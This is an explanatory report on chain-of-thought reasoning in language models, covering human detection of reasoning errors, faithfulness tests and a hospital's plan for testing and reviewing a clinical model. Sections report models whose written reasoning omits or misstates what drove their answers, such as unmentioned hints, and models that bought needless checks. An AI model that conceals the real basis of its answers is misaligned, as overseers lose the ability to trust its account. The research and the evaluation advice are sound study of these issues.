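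Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right needs the written steps to be valid. A correct proof establishes its conclusion even if the model had reached the answer before writing the proof. Someone who wants to know why the model gave that answer needs the chain of thought to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. For example, a model might reject a loan application because of the applicant's name but cite the applicant's low income. Even if the income is low and would be a sufficient reason for rejection, the chain of thought would have low faithfulness and would be a poor guide to how the model will treat the next applicant.

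### How often readers notice a flaw

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether it was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in the rest the researchers had removed a step, or added a contradiction or a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. They also varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" and "definitely". Each person said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

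| Planted error | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers had the most trouble spotting missing steps, which were also the most common error the researchers found in ordinary reasoning from six models. The 39.4% figure overstates how well readers detect errors, since 15.5% of readers reported an error where there was none.

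People who missed a planted error rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 and their trust in the system at 3.12, almost the same as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed the error gave much lower ratings (3.30 and 1.99). Noticing an error could make people disagree with the verdict, so these results don't prove that agreeing with it makes them careless. Average trust was below the middle of the scale even for sound reasoning, although the paper warns of "blind trust".

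When the reasoning was worded confidently, 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include sound reasoning, so part of the drop may come from sound reasoning being wrongly flagged less often. But the researchers asked all readers whether there was an error, which probably made them read more critically than they would in everyday use.

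### How explanations affect reliance

People tend to overestimate a model's reliability when they judge it by its explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read answers and explanations from three older models and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models wrote the explanations after choosing their answers, so the explanations were justifications rather than chains of thought.

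The models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates scored only about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in answers with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when the model only stated how sure it was. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with a statement of confidence alone (0.57).

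People's estimates were closer to the truth when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. This result comes from a simulation that selected the ratings in which wording and confidence happened to match. The matched wording did not make people's own answers to the questions more accurate.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how a reasoning model's full chain of thought affects people's judgment of its answers. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Few participants could solve the problems themselves, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

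| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This result does not support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right, which fits the one-sided argument better. With only 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could be due to chance, including the apparent advantage of giving arguments both for and against.

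The readers judged answers less accurately when they said that the chain of thought had helped them see how the model reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on whether readers can check it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Adding an explanation made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and left their accuracy about the same.

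Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that ChatGPT-5's explanations clearly helped people answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. People who saw only the model's answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time. The model itself was right on 60% of the chosen questions. With explanations, people accepted more of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5% without explanations. But on visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

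The logic study had only 20 people in each group, but the contrast is plausible. A logic question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it. A list of a student's habits doesn't determine whether the student will pass, so a reader can't verify an argument based on it.

People can also become less influenced by a model as they gain experience with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded people of false answers to science questions. When people got feedback on the answers, they relied less on a model with a poor record, though still more than they should have.

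### Testing whether the steps produced the answer

Reading a chain of thought cannot show whether the reasoning produced the answer. Researchers test this by changing the prompt or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

Changing the prompt can reveal influences on an answer that the model does not mention. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) summarises the early work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that when a bias in the prompt influenced a model's answer, the model gave other reasons for it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

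Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, studied eight models on commonsense questions and other tasks, most of which benefit little from written reasoning. They compared the answer each model favoured before reasoning with the one it gave afterwards:

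| Type of model | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, with a chain-of-thought prompt | 25% |
| Reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning | 24% |
| Trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 65% |

The instruction-tuned and reasoning models usually kept the answer they started with. When the reasoning models changed their answer, the change was more often for the better. The models trained by imitation were much less certain at the start, so reasoning could help them more. A model can consider the alternatives and return to its first choice, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect.

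The researchers also added hints to the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen answer. Some of the imitation-trained models moved steadily towards the suggested answer as they reasoned, without mentioning the hint. Their reasoning helped produce the answer but left out an important reason for it. Altering the reasoning alone would not reveal this omission, because it would only show that the answer depends on the written reasoning.

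### When the model needs its written steps

Jia and Mu took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step in its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows how often it then gave a wrong answer:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

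Altered reasoning steps led Gemma and Llama to wrong answers more often on the tests they found harder, even when the type of alteration was the same. Changing a number or an operation led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K's word problems, but in 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. A model can probably solve an easy problem again from the question, but has to build on its earlier steps to solve a hard one.

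The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people who labelled a random sample attributed wrong answers to the altered step in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The three tests still ranked in the same order. All three models are small, so the pattern may differ in larger ones.

A figure can be low because the model ignores the altered step, or because it corrects the error and still reaches the right answer. A model that corrects the error has made good use of the text. On GSM8K, Gemma usually ignored the altered step. The model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 seems to have corrected the error more often, although the labels that separate the two behaviours are unreliable.

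Even if a model can recover from one wrong number on GSM8K, it may still benefit from writing out its working. An error in the reasoning gives a reader more reason to doubt the answer when the problem is hard for the model than when it is easy.

### Training that rewards only the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with the usual reward for correct answers alone, and measured its reasoning before and after:

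- **Causal importance.** The researchers cut the chain of thought at every token and compared the probability of the final answer at that point with its probability after the full chain. The score is the average difference between the two, using a standard measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero if the answer is just as likely at every point as it is at the end.
- **Sufficiency.** They removed the answer from the chain of thought and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times.

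Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On a matrix rearrangement task, the model could become more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

On tasks where both scores ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. The model had apparently learned to solve those tasks without the written reasoning, which is less likely to happen on long mathematical problems.

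Developers can correct this. Adding rewards for causal importance and sufficiency improved both without lowering accuracy. Training the model on a few good examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning also improved both.

### What a reader can check

Written steps let a reader find arithmetic slips, false premises and missing facts that a bare answer would hide, even when the model did not need the steps to reach its answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people short solutions written by GPT-5, some of which contained a planted error. With plain step-by-step text, readers found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the sound solutions. When the solution began with a plan, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and reported an error in 19.2% of the sound solutions, although slightly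 more people preferred this format.

The study collected at most 50 judgments per format, and the solutions averaged about four steps. Readers would probably do much worse with several pages of a reasoning model's working. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the full working, and a summary may leave out the faulty step.

Fluent reasoning is not necessarily easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used other models as raters and found that more accurate models did not give explanations that made errors easier to spot. Training a model on preferences between answers may even make its errors harder to find. When raters saw explanations for one small model's wrong GSM8K answers that they had accepted without explanations, they rejected 72% of them before preference training and 60% afterwards.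 Explanations did not help people in a small test either. The 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them.

Length is just as ambiguous, because a long chain of thought may reflect a hard problem, a thorough check or reasoning that has strayed from the problem. Signs of care are somewhat more informative, since self-correction was associated with higher accuracy in the traces that Nyandwi and colleagues studied. But a phrase such as "let me check" does not show that the check was sound, and a reader can only find out by repeating the check.

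A reader who has to decide whether to accept an answer can do the following:

1. Before reading the reasoning, list what a good answer would have to take into account. This makes missing steps easier to notice. Park and colleagues found something similar with a model as the checker: when the prompt listed the types of error to look for, it found 79% of missing steps instead of 31%, with no more false alarms. They did not test such a list on people.
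2. Compare facts and quotations with the original source. In a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim. Explanations did not make participants rely too heavily on the model, perhaps because they had the evidence to hand.
3. Recalculate the numbers that the answer depends on.
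4. Make sure that the steps do not contradict one another and that the final answer follows from them.
5. Compare the solution with one that a second model wrote independently. Zhu and colleagues found that pointing out disagreements with other solutions helped their raters judge mathematical answers, while merely rewriting an explanation in a clearer style did not reliably help.

If every step passes a check, the answer is well supported, whether or not the model used those steps to reach it. If a step fails, the answer may still be right, but the reader needs another reason to believe it.

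## Deciding on use where errors are costly

If a model misreads a medical record, a patient may get the wrong treatment. Before a hospital uses a model, it needs to know how often the model will be wrong and how much harm its errors will cause. One of the largest tests of step-by-step prompting on real documents comes from medicine, and most models did worse with the prompt.

### Step-by-step prompts on clinical text

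*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. Tasks included naming a diagnosis, extracting events from a note and answering a question. The study compared prompting for only the final answer with prompting for step-by-step reasoning first. The overall score, from 0 to 100, averages accuracy with measures of correct extraction and of word overlap with a reference answer, so it is not the percentage of correct answers.

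The step-by-step prompt lowered the scores of 82 of the 95 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 44.8 to 43.3, DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1 and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7. The other 13 models gained between 0.1 and 2.2 points, and ten of them gained less than 1. When the researchers reworded both prompts in four ways and ran four of the models again, the step-by-step prompt still lowered their scores.

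Chain-of-thought prompting lowered scores most on the cases where the models reasoned at greatest length. The researchers sorted each model's cases by the length of its reasoning and compared chain-of-thought with direct prompting on the same cases. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5% of its direct-prompting score where its reasoning was shortest to 15% where it was longest. Losses were smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the record. Chains of thought that ended in wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations.

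OpenAI's o3 then checked the reasoning of four models for errors on three tasks that involved predicting death or making a diagnosis. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains of thought and in about a quarter of those from two large open models. Me-LLaMA-70B left out important facts 87.8% of the time, despite being specialised for medicine. A clinical expert agreed with o3 on nearly all the errors it reported in a sample, but that does not show how many errors o3 missed. The expert also noticed that models sometimes treated a patient's past conditions as current.

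The paper's title suggests that written reasoning in general fails on clinical text. Its own results for Qwen3 models support a narrower conclusion:

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off, answer only | Thinking off, step-by-step prompt | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 33.3 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 8 billion | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
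| 14 billion | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 30 billion | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 32 billion | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

On these tasks, turning on thinking, the models' trained reasoning, raised every model's answer-only score by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Without thinking, the step-by-step prompt recovered about 15% of that gain for the 30-billion-parameter model and none of it for the others. Adding the prompt while thinking was on lowered every score.

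The best case for the prompt is a later 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which Alibaba offers in separate instruction-tuned and thinking versions. The prompt raised the instruction-tuned version's score from 34.1 to 36.2, closing a little over a third of the gap to the thinking version, which scored 40.0 without the prompt.

Some of the damage may come from the format of the replies rather than from bad reasoning. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a usable answer to the step-by-step prompt more than 90% of the time, which suggests that other models often didn't. A hospital could fix this with a stricter format or a higher output limit.

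There is less evidence on newer models, apart from *Medmarks*, where reasoning versions usually did better. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models and two physicians on 125 questions from a Chinese qualifying exam in prenatal ultrasound. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the five, though the chief physician scored highest. With 125 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the result does not show that the models were as good as the physicians.

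Results also vary widely with the task. In *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies of older models, the best model's accuracy at naming the main diagnosis ranged from 25% to 97.8%. No clinical comparison of the flagship models of late 2026 seems to be as broad as Wu and colleagues', so a hospital has to measure the effect of reasoning on its own work.

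### Diagnostic probabilities

Clinicians estimate a patient's chance of having a disease before testing, called the pre-test probability, and revise it as results come in. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* warns in its subtitle that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". The probability that a model assigns to the word "pneumonia" depends on the note's wording as well as on how common pneumonia is among such patients.

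*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes a way to test token probabilities during a diagnosis. After each new finding, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each candidate diagnosis from the probabilities of the tokens in its name. With thinking on, they do this after the model has reasoned. They also insert evidence for a wrong diagnosis and measure the probability the model then assigns to that diagnosis. A hospital could use this design and also record the model's stated confidence, because token probabilities are unreliable after written reasoning.

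A prompt can ask for the probability directly. One of the prompts in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tells the model to start from how common the condition is in the general population and update on the evidence. It then requires the model to output only two lines, one with a number for "No" and one with a number for "Yes". As with Freedman and Toni's prompt, a model without a thinking mode has nowhere to do the calculation.

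The general population may also be the wrong starting point. Suppose a test detects 90% of patients with a disease and gives a false alarm for 5% of those without it:

| | General clinic | Specialist ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, out of 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct positive results | 18 | 180 |
| False alarms | 49 | 40 |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 27% | 82% |

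A model that answered 82% after every positive result would be well calibrated on the ward but far too confident in the clinic. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a developer's published calibration figures alone how far to trust the model's probabilities.

Even a well-calibrated probability may not show a clinician why the model is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between symptoms that fit several diseases and a case too unusual for the model to judge reliably. A model might give a probability of 50% in both situations, but overlapping symptoms call for more testing, while an unusual case should go to a person.

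### Defining the error and choosing the cases

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read discharge notes and list the follow-up tests each patient needs. A missed test costs an average of $500 in delayed treatment and extra visits, and a nurse can check one note for $5. An unnecessary test might cost only $60, so the hospital should count the two errors separately. It also needs to know how often staff miss tests now, because the model only has to improve on the current process.

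The trial has to use the exact model version, prompt, reasoning setting and output limit that the hospital will use. Wu and colleagues' scores for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 ranged from 32.8 to 41.0 depending only on the prompt and the thinking mode, so a result reported only for "Qwen3" would be of little use to the hospital.

Recent notes from the hospital's own wards make the best test cases. Clinicians should write the correct list for each note without seeing the model's output, because it could influence them.

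A random sample will contain few rare cases. If one note in 200 calls for a scan for suspected cancer, 3,000 notes will include about 15 of them. A model that missed all 15 could still be right on 99.5% of the notes. If it missed none, its true miss rate on such notes could still be as high as 18%. The hospital should collect extra notes of this kind and report the model's results on them separately. When it calculates the overall error rate, it has to weight these notes by how often they occur in practice.

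Disguised cases test whether the model reads the details or just recognises a familiar pattern, as several models did in the golden sheep problem. An evaluator can write pairs of notes that differ in one important fact, such as whether the patient has a blood clot now or had one ten years ago. This pair would show whether the model confuses past and current conditions, an error that Wu and colleagues' expert noticed. In another pair, one note could include an extra finding that suggests a common but wrong diagnosis.

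The evaluator should run each case several times, since a good average can hide inconsistent answers. Wu and colleagues turned off random sampling for nearly all their tests, but a hospital's system may leave it on.

### How many cases a test needs

A test that finds no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

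(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

With no errors in 300 cases, the hospital can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, and more if the model makes any errors at all:

| Errors found | Upper bound | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 4,750 |
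| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |

A good model can easily fail the smallest test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. The hospital would do better to plan for about 1,050 cases, where such a model would make about five errors and roughly meet the 1% limit.

The test cases have to be independent. Running 30 notes ten times each gives 30 cases, not 300, and the model is likely to make the same mistake on several notes about the same patient. If the team changes the prompt after looking at the errors, it needs new cases, because the revised prompt may work only on the old ones.

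### When to skip human review

If nobody reviews a note, the expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. Skipping a $5 review makes sense only when

(1 − accuracy) × $500 < $5

so accuracy has to be above 99%. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

This has to be the model's actual accuracy on the hospital's own cases. If a model's stated confidence is 99% but it is right only 90% of the time, skipping review loses an average of $50 per note, not $5. Over 1,000 notes, the hospital would lose $50,000 to save $5,000 in reviews.

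Suppose the hospital's test produces these results:

| Stated confidence | Share of notes | Measured accuracy | Expected loss without review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% or more | 50% | 99.5% | $2.50 | Skip review |
| 90% to 98% | 30% | 97% | $15 | Review |
| Below 90% | 20% | 85% | $75 | Review |

If reviews catch every error, this policy costs an average of $3.75 per note, compared with $5 for reviewing everything. This modest saving depends on the measured accuracy of the top group. The hospital would have to test about 2,100 notes to get 1,050 cases in that group.

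Reviewers do not catch every error. If nurses catch only 40% of the model's errors, roughly as often as Park and colleagues' readers flagged reasoning with a missing step, a $5 review is worth buying only when accuracy is below 97.5%:

0.4 × (1 − 0.975) × $500 = $5

The lower threshold does not mean the system has become safer. At 90% accuracy, the hospital would pay $5 for the review and still lose $30 on average to errors the nurse missed. It might gain more by improving the review, for instance by having the nurse read the note before seeing the model's list.

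An average cost can also hide rare errors that cost far more. If missing a cancer scan costs $50,000, the accuracy threshold for those notes is 99.99%, and proving that accuracy would take about 30,000 cases without an error. Hospitals are unlikely to run such a test, so a person should review every note that might involve cancer. The model should not be the only means of finding those notes, because a simple search for words such as "mass" and "nodule" would catch some that it overlooks.

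### Letting a model decide when to check

A hospital could instead tell the model what errors and reviews cost and let it decide which notes need checking. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested this kind of judgment in 324 simulated scenarios. In each, a model worked with imperfect partners and made three decisions in turn, such as whether to rely on a partner, test its work or help it improve. The prompt gave all the costs and the rules governing the partners' performance, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every stage.

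| Model | All three decisions right | Chose to learn when it paid off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 of 15 |

The last column covers scenarios in which the best first move cost slightly more at the time but showed how reliable a partner was.

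Most of the models bought too many tests. In one scenario, a team could pay 0.30 to test a source before relying on it. The result would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average, so testing raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Six of the seven models still bought the test. Across the 32 scenarios of this type in which testing was a mistake, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total, 61 of which would have had no value even if they had been free.

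Some models also skipped tests that would have been worth running. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 scenarios and Qwen3.8 27B in 5. So a model that checks often may not be checking the right things.

Chu and Huang also supplied the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, so that the models only had to choose an action. With these, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight and made five new ones.

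The scenarios are artificial, each model went through them only once, and the study did not compare reasoning settings. Still, a real hospital is harder, because nobody there can give the model exact probabilities. Writing the review threshold into ordinary software is safer, because the software will apply it the same way every time.

GPT-5.6 Sol still needs a measured threshold despite its near-perfect score, because a model can make excellent decisions with the probabilities it is given and still produce bad probabilities itself. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* describes an audit in which the same model was clearly overconfident.

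### Checks that do not rely on the model's account

Reading the chain of thought is not a reliable check, so the hospital also needs checks that don't depend on it.

Ordinary software can do the calculations, such as working out the date of a follow-up test due six weeks after discharge. It can also calculate a dose from the patient's weight, which avoids some of the trouble with numbers and units found in Wu and colleagues' study.

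The system can also require the model to copy the sentence that supports each test on its list, and a program can confirm that the sentence appears in the note. This catches invented quotations, but a person still has to judge whether a real sentence supports the test. It also doesn't detect tests that the model left out.

To catch omissions, the hospital needs a second method that works from the note rather than the model's list. This might be a set of fixed rules, such as a repeat blood test for everyone who starts a certain drug, or another model that sees only the note. If each method missed 5% of the necessary tests and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 0.25%. But a badly written note will probably cause errors in both, so the hospital has to measure how often they miss the same test.

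Finally, the hospital should find out what happened to the patients. If it looks only at notes that nurses reviewed, it will miss the errors in the notes they didn't review. A nurse could check a random 2% of those unreviewed notes, at an average cost of 10 cents per unreviewed note. With 1,000 unreviewed notes a week, this would give 20 checks a week, or 300 in 15 weeks. Patients who return with a problem may reveal serious errors sooner.

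The hospital should repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt, the reasoning setting or the form of the notes. The new test should include fresh cases as well as those the old version got wrong, since a prompt that fixes one error can cause another. Nurses should go back to reviewing every note until the results are in. The hospital should also ask the supplier for a fixed model version, because it cannot retest after an update it does not know about.

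### What official rules require

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be accurate and open to human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, AI medical devices belong to the later group and will also remain subject to existing device law.

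*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life and requires providers to declare that level in the instructions. It sets no minimum. A hospital can use the declared figure to choose which systems to test, but the figure may come from patients very different from the hospital's own.

*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The article does not require a person to review every output of a medical system.

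The technical standards that would help companies meet these requirements are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, and replacing the underlying model might count as such a change. Existing systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

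The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software does not count as a device. To qualify, software must work from medical information, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that gives recommendations to patients counts as a device.

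The nonbinding guidance recommends supporting professionals' review with a plain description of the method, the data behind it, the results of validation studies, and any missing or unexpected information about the patient. A chain of thought could help explain how the software reached a recommendation for one patient, but it cannot replace validation results. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a proper review and automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

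The FDA's definition of automation bias includes failures to act. A nurse who checks the tests on the model's list but doesn't look for missing ones would be making this kind of error.

These conditions complicate the plan to skip review for high-confidence notes. If a supplier intends hospitals to act on the output without review, the product would probably not meet the FDA's condition, however accurate it is. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts complaints that the 2022 version of the guidance imposed conditions with no basis in the statute.

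### When a better model costs less than more checks

All this testing and review is expensive, and a hospital might reasonably prefer to spend the money on a better model. Suppose it handles 10,000 discharge notes a year and can choose between two models:

| | Cheaper model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a missed test | 2% | 0.5% |
| Annual cost of errors without review | $100,000 | $25,000 |
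| Annual cost of reviewing every note | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Even if reviewers catch every error, the cheaper model costs $50,000 a year in reviews. The better model, used without review, costs $25,000 a year in errors, so it saves money if it adds less than $2.50 to the price of each note. Turning on a thinking mode usually costs far less than that. If reviewers miss some errors, the case for the better model is stronger.

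But the hospital cannot know that the better model's error rate is 0.5% without testing it. If the rate turned out to be 2%, skipping review would cost $100,000 a year. If clinicians charged $20 per note to write the correct list, a test of 1,050 notes would cost $21,000, most of the first year's saving.

The hospital can reduce that expense by starting with full review, which it would need anyway until it trusts the model. At 10,000 notes a year, it would collect 1,050 reviewed notes in about six weeks. Some reviewers would have to work without seeing the model's list so the hospital could estimate how many errors the others miss.

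A clinic with 200 notes a year would need more than five years to run the same test, and the model would probably change before the test ended. Reviewing every note would cost the clinic only $1,000 a year, so it has little reason to try anything else.
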